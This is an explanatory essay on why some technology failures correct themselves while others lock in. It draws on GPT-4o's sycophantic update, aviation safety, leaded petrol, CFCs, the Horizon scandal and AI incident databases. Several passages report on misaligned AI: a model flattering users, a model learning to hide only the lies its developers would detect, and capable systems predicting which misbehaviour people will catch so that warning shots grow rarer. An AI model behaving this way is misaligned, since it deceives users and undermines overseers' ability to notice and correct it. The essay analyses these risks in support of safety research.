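# Which AI failures correct themselves and which lock in

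## What does it mean for an AI failure to correct itself or to ratchet?

Some AI failures are corrected after they first cause harm, while others become harder to undo. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users and fed their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A flaw in the safeguards of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep, tends to spread instead. The developer cannot recall the copies, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and every further download gives the flawed model to more people.

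Researchers have no agreed names for these two kinds of failure. A *self-correcting failure* causes harm that prompts responses that make the failure rarer or less harmful. The responses usually come from people, who complain, sue, regulate or switch to a rival product. The term does not refer to a model fixing its own answer. A *ratcheting failure* becomes harder to correct because of its own effects as it continues. It can end in *lock-in*, a state that persists because leaving it is too difficult or expensive, or because nobody able to change it wants to. The *time to correction* is the time from the first harm until that kind of harm is rare or has stopped. It can be long even for a self-correcting failure.

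### The correction loop

The *correction loop* is the series of conditions that must all hold for a harm to be corrected. Someone has to notice the harm and find its cause. Someone, often a different person, needs a reason and the power to act, and then the fix has to work.

Incentives that managers set up to improve a product can keep people from noticing its faults. In an invented example from *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on how to make AI systems do what people intend, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors. The dashboard improves but the customers' experience doesn't, and nobody fixes the errors because nobody sees them. The essay extends the point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Training removes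 the faults that raters catch, while those they systematically overlook survive and become harder to see. One objection is that large organisations have always hidden problems from themselves and have mostly coped. The essay responds that twentieth-century technology could do only so much damage. This addresses how much harm hidden faults can cause, but not how often they surface in time.

A well-documented complaint changes nothing unless it reaches someone who can act on it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty and institutional learning, uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for an institution's capacity to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. An advisory panel lacks this capacity if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. An agency that reviews a system and then keeps it may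 still have this capacity, provided the agency records its reasons and can revisit the decision. A particular concern that an identified decision-maker answered is therefore much better evidence than an audit office on an organisation chart.

People who know about a problem and have the power to fix it may still lack a reason to act. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which analyses whether AI systems that seek power against people's intentions could cause a catastrophe, uses climate change as a comparison. The greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emitters' incentives still do not reflect the full social cost of their emissions. The paper also gives an example of a fix that only appears to work. Developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. They then see less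 lying and move on, although the underlying problem remains.

### Four questions about one failure

People who disagree about whether a failure "corrects itself" are often answering different questions:

- Can anyone undo this victim's harm?
- Does this kind of failure become rarer?
- Does the wider trend reverse?
- Does the ability to correct survive?

A failure can be corrected even when its harm can't be undone. After a fatal plane crash, *restoration*, the return of things to how they were before the harm, is impossible. Relatives can receive at most *compensation*, which makes up for harm that nobody can undo. Yet investigators may trace the crash to a faulty part, and airlines may replace that part across their fleets, making the same kind of crash rarer. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage the dangers of technology, describes fatal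 accidents in civil aviation as still in long-term decline. Harm can also be undone without the failure being corrected. Suppose a company's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong refund and the company pays the difference in full, but the chatbot makes the same mistake with another customer the next morning. If the mistake was already public knowledge, its return is a *recurrence*.

The wider trend can also worsen while engineers remove one cause after another. If air traffic grew fast enough, total deaths could rise even as each flight became safer. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that people overlook harms that build up through daily use because they focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents. One of its cases is sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to flatter its users. OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update in 2025, but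 that dealt with one release and provided little evidence about how years of agreeable conversation affect millions of users. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies the idea to existential risk, contrasting the usual picture of a single decisive catastrophe with one in which smaller social harms accumulate until they cross a critical threshold. Both papers offer arguments about mechanisms more than measurements, and Li, Jiang and Liu use social media as a source of hypotheses without assuming that repeated AI use is harmful.

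A failure ratchets if people lose the ability to correct it. If a plane crash also destroyed the flight recorders and put the investigators out of work, the next crash of that kind would be no worse for its passengers, but it would be much harder to prevent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how failures spread from one part of society to another, describes a more realistic case in which a communications failure hinders emergency coordination, which delays repairs, which prolongs the communications failure. AI failures put *oversight capacity* at risk, meaning the skill, time, access and authority that people need to notice and stop a system's errors. In the extreme case, which Bengio and colleagues' report calls loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also stresses that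 responses can dampen a disruption, and that analysts have to establish the direction and strength of the feedback for each system separately.

### A model of growth and correction

A short calculation makes the distinction more exact. Let

next month's harm = this month's harm × (1 + growth − correction)

where growth is the monthly rate at which the harm would spread if nobody responded, and correction is the rate at which responses remove it. The numbers that follow are illustrative and come from no data set.

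If harm grows by 10% a month and correction removes 15%, harm shrinks by 5% a month, and 100 units fall to about 54 in a year. If correction removes only 5%, harm grows by 5% a month, and 100 units rise to about 180. The outcome depends only on the gap between the two rates, so a harm can get worse even as people work harder to correct it, if it spreads faster than they correct it.

Fixed rates leave out the ratchet, because a ratcheting failure weakens its own correction. A simple way to put this in is to let correction fall as harm spreads:

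correction = 0.15 − 0.0002 × harm

Growth stays at 10%. The tipping point is 250 units of harm, where the two rates are equal. At 200 units, correction is 11%, so the harm shrinks, while at 300 units correction is 9%, so the harm grows.

| Correction rate | Harm at the start | After one month | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, fixed | 100 | 95 | 54 |
| 5%, fixed | 100 | 105 | 180 |
| 0.15 − 0.0002 × harm | 200 | 198 | 172 |
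| 0.15 − 0.0002 × harm | 300 | 303 | 356 |

The bottom two rows describe the same failure, with the same growth and the same rule for correction, but it corrects itself at one scale and ratchets at the other. Timing matters for the same reason. Suppose a regulator can order a single clean-up that removes 60 units of harm. At 300 units, the clean-up brings harm down to 240, which is below the tipping point, so it keeps shrinking without further help. A year later, the same clean-up takes harm from 356 to 296, and the growth resumes. Harm rises gradually during that year, by only 1% in the first month, so the situation is easy to mistake for a stable one.

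One reason correction might weaken as a harm spreads is that people come to depend on the system causing it. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) formally models a hypothetical city whose traffic lights are run by an adaptive controller. In the model, as the city relies on the controller more, its staff put off manual intervention and the signals respond less readily to emergency vehicles. The controller also retunes itself on traffic patterns it helped create, until the congestion is hard to reverse without outside intervention. The trouble comes from repetition and scale, not from a malfunction at any single step.

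GPT-4o is a mild example of a model becoming harder to remove. In August 2025, four months after the flattering update, OpenAI withdrew the whole model when it launched GPT-5, then restored it within 24 hours because paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that users' attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some of those users had said they needed more time to move their work, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it set the model's final retirement for February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it. OpenAI made the August withdrawal as part of a product launch, not in response to a harm, so the episode is evidence only about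 how hard it is to remove a model that people rely on. Users' objections delayed the removal by about six months, which is far from lock-in.

The falling correction rate is also an assumption, and many failures will not fit it. Harm often draws attention, which strengthens correction. If the correction rate were 0.05 + 0.0002 × harm, then harm below 250 units would grow, harm above 250 would shrink, and the total would settle near 250. Such a failure corrects itself only partly, because below that level too few people care enough to remove the remaining harm.

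A *warning shot*, a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that could prompt action against a larger danger, works through this kind of response. According to the 2022 analysis of power-seeking AI, serious incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. It cites nuclear accidents, which contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. That reduction was plausibly harmful on balance, so a strong correction is not always a good one. But the analysis also suggests that warning shots may become rarer as AI systems become more capable, because such systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch. The response would then weaken as the danger grew, and people might mistake the lack of incidents for success.

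### The Collingridge dilemma

The model depends on someone knowing how large a harm is and how fast it spreads, but with a new technology, often nobody does. The British historian of science David Collingridge made this problem the centre of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but people know too little to justify it. By the time the harm is apparent, "control has become costly and slow". He called this the dilemma of control, and most writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

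Collingridge illustrated the dilemma with the car, an example retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. It is closely related to what economists call path dependence, in which early choices narrow later ones.

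Collingridge thought better forecasting could not solve the problem and advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and is inexpensive to repair. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain what this means for a planner who cannot yet tell what will go wrong. Options with low fixed costs are preferable because abandoning them wastes less. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure make the response to a mistake slower and more expensive. By this standard, a model that a company runs on its own servers does fairly well, at least until people build their work around it, while a model that the company has released for download does badly from the first day.

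Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Even if mistakes are certain, they may be too trivial to justify an expensive safeguard. So the advice needs some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. The objection seems right, but it weakens the advice less than it might appear to, because total ignorance is rare. Croy points out that the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, and settles on a more modest rule that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. The case for spending more than that rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

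The dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways that regulators know how to limit, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. Rules lag behind the technology and then catch up, but the article adds that this depends on nature being able to bear the burden in the meantime without sudden collapse or irreversible change. General-purpose AI closely fits the article's description of the technologies that are hardest to control: those that cause harm in new ways, those whose risk depends heavily on how people respond, or those whose capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined.

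### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem in AI policy, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers can entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

The evidence dilemma overlaps heavily with Collingridge's, in which an early regulator knows too little to act well. The word "entrench" adds the risk that the regulator's mistake will last, since a bad rule can acquire defenders and compliance departments much as a bad technology acquires customers. Remedies can ratchet too, so the advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct also applies to them.

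One partial solution is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes company and government frameworks that trigger specific protective measures when new evidence of a risk appears, and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The first kind helps only if the evidence arrives while the measure can still work. In the model above, the clean-up that removes 60 units has to happen before harm reaches 310. Requiring evidence of safety before release avoids that problem but delays some models that would have done no harm.

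Policymakers can also go looking for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues for this using early research on global warming and the ozone hole. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their predictions led people to check.

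## What did it take to correct the failures of earlier technologies?

Most AI systems in wide use are only a few years old, so it is too early to know how most of their failures will turn out. Older technologies have longer records. Aircraft, leaded petrol, the gases that thinned the ozone layer and a British accounting system all did serious harm, and in each case people eventually dealt with the cause. This took about two years for one aircraft fault and almost a century for leaded petrol.

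### Commercial aviation

The risk of dying on a flight, measured as deaths per passenger boarding, has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* describes this research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
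| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts about half as many fatal accidents in 2016–2025 as in the decade before, even though departures rose 22%.

The way countries investigate crashes accounts for much of the improvement in aviation safety. The Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, requires the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate in order to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out in 1974, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The department also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and runs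 air traffic control, so investigators who stayed there would have had to judge their own colleagues. Pilots also report their own near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally waives penalties for honest mistakes that they report, so the industry learns about many faults before they cause deaths.

Engineers turned the findings into equipment. One common kind of fatal crash used to be "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or the sea. The jets that entered service from 1980 had electronic navigation displays and gained terrain warnings, and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts their rate of such accidents 87% below the previous generation's. The next generation, from 1988, has flight computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits, and its rate of crashes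 from loss of control is 91% below that of the 1980 generation. Airbus sells these newer jets, and airlines with better training may be more likely to fly them, so the equipment doesn't account for all of the improvement. It probably accounts for much of it, because each change in equipment went with a fall in the kind of accident it was designed to prevent.

Regulators can also ground an aircraft, though they don't always do it in time. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In an analysis later published by a US House of Representatives committee, the FAA estimated that the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia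 in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China and the European Union had done so, and lifted the order on November 18, 2020, according to its *737 MAX Timeline* (2020). The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required corrective work on each existing aircraft and new training for pilots before any of them flew passengers again. The fault's likely cause was known within weeks of the first crash, but the FAA was slow to act on it.

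Many countries do not finish their air accident investigations. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that states had completed only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the convention requires. The share was 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19% in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate. It is unclear how much the missing reports contribute to that rate, because African airlines also fly more propeller aircraft and countries can apply lessons from crashes elsewhere. Barnett and Reig Torra found 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in the least safe group of countries as in the safest, but risk in the least safe group also roughly halved. Those countries presumably benefited from aircraft and procedures improved through investigations elsewhere.

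The yearly totals also depend on which accidents are counted. Boeing and Airbus both leave out Air India flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Boeing therefore counts 67 deaths on board in 2025, while IATA, which also covers propeller aircraft, counts 394. The long decline is large enough to appear in either count.

### Leaded petrol

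Scientists warned about leaded petrol within a few years of its invention. Chemistry World (2021) recounts that chemists at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead improved engine performance. In 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery were hospitalised with convulsions, and five died. The US Surgeon General called a conference the following year, where the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would poison the public slowly. Manufacturers suspended sales while a government committee examined 252 drivers and garage workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but urged further study because wider use might do harm that a few months of tests could not detect.

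The government did not pay for that study. For the next four decades the industry funded most research on lead and health, much of it in the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, who was also medical adviser to the additive's manufacturer. Kehoe held that lead was a natural part of the body and harmless below a threshold, and that anyone who wanted restrictions had to prove otherwise. The correction loop failed at the search for a cause, because the scientists best placed to find it depended on companies that would be harmed by the findings. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

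Two developments outside that circle restarted the loop. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had measured lead to work out the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. Then carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to cut other pollutants. Lead ruins a converter, so most new American cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975. Drivers' switch to unleaded had little to do with lead poisoning, but it produced the missing evidence. Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that average lead levels in Americans' blood had fallen by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency then cut the lead permitted in petrol by about 90%, and a full ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

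Elsewhere the phase-out took longer. When the United Nations Environment Programme began its campaign in 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to its *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Some refineries needed costly upgrades, and local oil dealers and lead producers resisted. One of those producers, Innospec, which made the additive, pleaded guilty in British and American courts in 2010 over bribes paid to officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep sales going. Algeria's service stations were the last to stop selling leaded petrol, in July 2021, 97 years after the refinery deaths. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

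Ending sales of leaded petrol did not remove the lead already released. Lead doesn't break down in soil, and bone stores it for decades. Resongles and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2021) estimated that up to 40% of the lead in London's airborne particles came from petrol that Britain had stopped selling two decades earlier. Nor can anyone reverse the damage to children's developing brains. UNEP mentions studies that suggest a loss of 5 to 10 IQ points. People corrected this failure in the sense that new lead emissions from cars have stopped, but only after much of the harm had become permanent.

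### CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, one of the chemists who developed leaded petrol, also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies, dates the first clear warning about CFCs to 1974. That year, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

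In 1978, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans based on some early research and the hypothesis that they damage the ozone layer, although nobody had yet observed the damage. Other uses kept growing. The Option Space, a newsletter that reviews past disasters for lessons about AI governance, slightly oversimplifies this history when it says the chemical industry used the uncertainty to hold off regulation until 1985.

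In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but NASA's software had flagged them as possible errors, and its scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. The British scientists established the loss first, using ground measurements kept since the 1950s with a fairly simple instrument.

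The Option Space argues that this discovery led to action only because so much else was ready. UNEP had a negotiating framework in place, and DuPont, the largest producer, had profitable substitutes and so came to support regulation. The claim about substitutes is disputable, because DuPont had largely shelved its search for them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and in 1986 it estimated that they were about five years away if regulation made them worth developing. On that reading, the substitutes were as much a result of the threat of a treaty as a cause of the treaty. Either way, DuPont could expect to sell whatever replaced CFCs. Makers of tetraethyl lead had no such prospect, which is probably one reason they fought regulation for so much longer.

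Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what caused the ozone hole. The original text required industrial countries only to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. It also required regular scientific reviews, and the parties tightened it to a full phase-out in 1990, then in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. This is a practical way around the Collingridge dilemma, because the first step was modest enough for governments to agree to with incomplete evidence and easy to strengthen afterwards. Countries have now phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances relative to 1990.

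The atmosphere responds much more slowly. One common CFC survives for about a century after release. The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP estimated in their 2022 assessment that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, 79 years after the treaty. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The harm had recurred despite the ban, and people corrected it within a few years because the atmosphere was still being monitored.

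### The Post Office Horizon system

The Horizon case is the closest of the four to a modern AI failure, because the fault lay in software whose output people trusted over the word of those it affected. Horizon is the accounting system of the Post Office, a company owned by the British government. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most of those branches. If Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible and demanded payment.

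Subpostmasters noticed the errors almost at once. Many later testified that helpline staff told them nobody else had the problem. The Post Office dismissed some subpostmasters and prosecuted others, since in England and Wales it could bring criminal cases itself. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them prosecuted by the Post Office. The Post Office was thus the system's operator, the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

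A change in the law made the errors harder to expose. Until April 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it was burdensome and that most computer errors were easy to detect or came from mistakes in entering data. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. To produce such evidence, subpostmasters needed technical records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office, but they had difficulty getting them disclosed if they could not point to a specific fault.

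Each conviction also reinforced the failure by making Horizon look more reliable and the next defendant more likely to plead guilty. After a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer hoped in an email that the case would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

The presumption was only partly to blame. Defendants could rebut it, and prosecutors had often satisfied the old rule with a routine certificate. When the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. A barrister had told the Post Office in 2013 that its expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had kept known bugs from the courts. The Post Office then stopped most prosecutions but did not tell the people it had already convicted. An honest prosecutor would have caught many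 of the errors under either rule, but the presumption removed one of the few points at which a dishonest or incurious one would have had to check.

People outside the Post Office forced the correction. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and 555 people eventually sued. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The courts still reopened convictions one at a time, and they had overturned fewer than 100 by January 2024, when a television drama caused a public outcry. That May, 25 years after the rollout, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once, and Scotland followed. The government has since paid more than £1 billion in compensation, but it could not undo the prison sentences people had served, and the public inquiry reported in 2025 that at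 least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The 2024 law did not change the legal presumption that computers work correctly, and the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it in January 2025.

### Path dependence and the QWERTY dispute

Leaded petrol and Horizon both lasted long after people had good reason to abandon them. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives a general economic account of how this can happen, using a model of two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them.

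Suppose that half of all buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and that they arrive in random order. For a buyer who prefers A, let

value of A = 10 + 0.1 × (number of earlier A adopters)

value of B = 8 + 0.1 × (number of earlier B adopters)

and let the numbers be the other way round for a buyer who prefers B. At first everyone buys the technology they like. But if B happens to get more than 20 adopters ahead, its larger following is worth more than 2 points, and even buyers who prefer A choose B. From then on everyone buys B and its lead can only grow. The same holds for A. With these illustrative numbers, one side or the other locks in after 441 buyers on average. Nobody can tell at the start which it will be, and it need not be the better one. If B would have improved faster with use, a chance run of buyers who liked A can still shut it out, because no single buyer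 has a reason to pay for improvements that will benefit later ones.

Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the best-known example of lock-in. Typewriter makers settled on the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, partly to stop the type bars of early machines from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cites a US Navy experiment in which its greater speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. If that result is right, most typists have kept using a slower layout for most of a century.

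In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found serious flaws in the Navy study and signs that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in it. In a 1956 trial for the US government, ten typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they still improved less than a group who had stayed with QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters accuse that trial's author of bias too, so the size of any advantage is unsettled, but it is plainly not as large or obvious as in the legend.

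The two economists then argued more broadly, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), that if a better technology would save people more than it costs to switch, somebody can usually profit by organising the switch, for example by giving early adopters a discount or free training. They accept that history shapes which technology wins, and that a choice can look sensible at the time and prove regrettable later. But they doubt that markets often stay with a technology when people know of a better one that is worth the cost of switching, and they found no convincing case of it.

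I think this objection defeats QWERTY as evidence but leaves most of what matters for harmful technologies.

The profit argument works only if the person who would gain from the switch can pay for it. A typist can buy a better keyboard, but a child who breathes lead cannot pay a refinery to stop using it. Liebowitz and Margolis also set aside choices made in honest ignorance, because nobody was at fault. Collingridge worried about exactly those choices, since the good intentions of carmakers in 1908 did not make cars any less expensive to change in 1960. Anyone who claims that a technology has locked in should therefore show how much it would cost to abandon it, and whether the people it harms have any say in whether that cost is paid.

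### How often are the warnings wrong?

In all four histories, people acted too late, which suggests that regulators should respond sooner to early warnings, though they will then sometimes respond to dangers that don't exist. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* contains only case studies of missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

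*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, examines 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner checked each case against scientific reviews. They counted it as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later science showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not there. The chapter's list of cases breaks down as follows.

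| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Science still undecided | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk would create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Of the alleged false alarms, 28 turned out to be about real hazards, including damage to the ozone layer. The four that were actually false alarms were a 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did far less damage than expected.

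Four in 88 is not the rate at which regulators raise false alarms, because critics picked the cases and Hansen and Tickner counted undecided ones as not false. Of the 32 cases they treated as settled, four, or one in eight, were false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that their criteria can label a risk "real" when nobody has demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Some entries on the list are doubtful, such as the flavouring monosodium glutamate, and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently. Their review gives good grounds for distrusting critics' lists of false alarms, but much weaker grounds for concluding that false alarms are "few and far between".

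The four cases also let us compare the consequences of mistaken precautions. After a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, which was more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, which would have kept the choice open. Others feared, reasonably given what they knew, that distribution would then take too long. The saccharin label was a much easier mistake to reverse, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2000.

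### The cases that leave no record

These histories are not a random sample. The Option Space explains that it chose its disasters partly because they are well documented and often mentioned in debates about AI, and the same is true of the four here. Failures usually become famous because they lasted a long time or killed many people, so famous failures will make correction look slower than it normally is.

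The distortion can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers fix 900 of 1,000 failures within a month and take years to fix the other 100. If 1% of the quick fixes and half of the slow ones become well known, a historian will find 9 quick fixes and 50 slow ones, and may conclude that 85% of failures are slow to correct when the true figure is 10%. Aviation is unusual in keeping records of near misses, which partly explains why its improvement is so well documented.

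There is also a bias in the other direction, because people cannot record a failure that they have blamed on something else. By 2010, British courts had convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of crimes of dishonesty over shortfalls created by faulty accounting software, so court records did not show the harm the software had done.

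## Do AI incident databases show that lessons are learned?

Aviation's long decline in deaths is visible because investigators examine crashes and analysts count flights as well as accidents. AI has no such system, but it has several public databases of incidents, events in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. These databases clearly show that the same kinds of failure keep happening after they become public knowledge. They can't show whether those failures are becoming rarer relative to how much people use AI, and they contain little about what anyone fixed.

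### How the databases collect cases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) hoping to repeat aviation's success (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Anyone can submit a news report through a web form. Editors review it and group it with other reports of the same event. Each entry gives a date, a description, the alleged developer of the system, the alleged deployer (whoever was running it) and the people or organisations harmed. Contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred or nearly did.

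AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions and relies mainly on news and trade media. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news coverage, so it can process far more articles than volunteer editors can.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. It uses language models to classify each incident, based on the AIID's reports, by severity of harm, risk tier under the EU's AI Act, cause, and broad and narrow categories of risk.

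### What companies said afterwards

Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. They intended the tag for official public statements in which a developer or deployer directly acknowledges what happened. When Richards and her colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents. Editors had tagged 163 of those reports, about 48 incidents.

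Most of the tagged reports were not official responses. Many described what victims, parents or legislators did. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist or regulator, often trying to shift the blame. For example, when a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust the algorithm.

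The paper counts official responses as 5 out of 64 in its results but 5 out of 163 in its discussion. The second figure is probably right because it matches the paper's statement that 97% of the tagged reports did not qualify.

One of the five statements concerned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its launch in 2016. A Microsoft vice president responded with a blog post titled *Learning from Tay's introduction*. Another came from a company whose security robot had run into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images, including racially diverse Nazis. Each company promised to learn and improve, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in the statements about what it had learned or would do differently.

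This is weak evidence that the companies learned nothing. A company can repair a fault without announcing it, and the editors can only tag reports that somebody submits. But other companies can learn little from a repair that nobody describes, and the database was created to share such lessons.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One organisation both developed and ran the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. The paper's explanation is that when victims have nobody to complain to, they turn to the public and lawmakers instead. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school circulated in 2023, parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and one student and her mother went to Washington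 to argue for a new law. The editors tagged 21 responses to that incident. The explanation is plausible, but 29% of the 48 incidents with a response is only about 14, and the tag captured public outcry more than corrective action.

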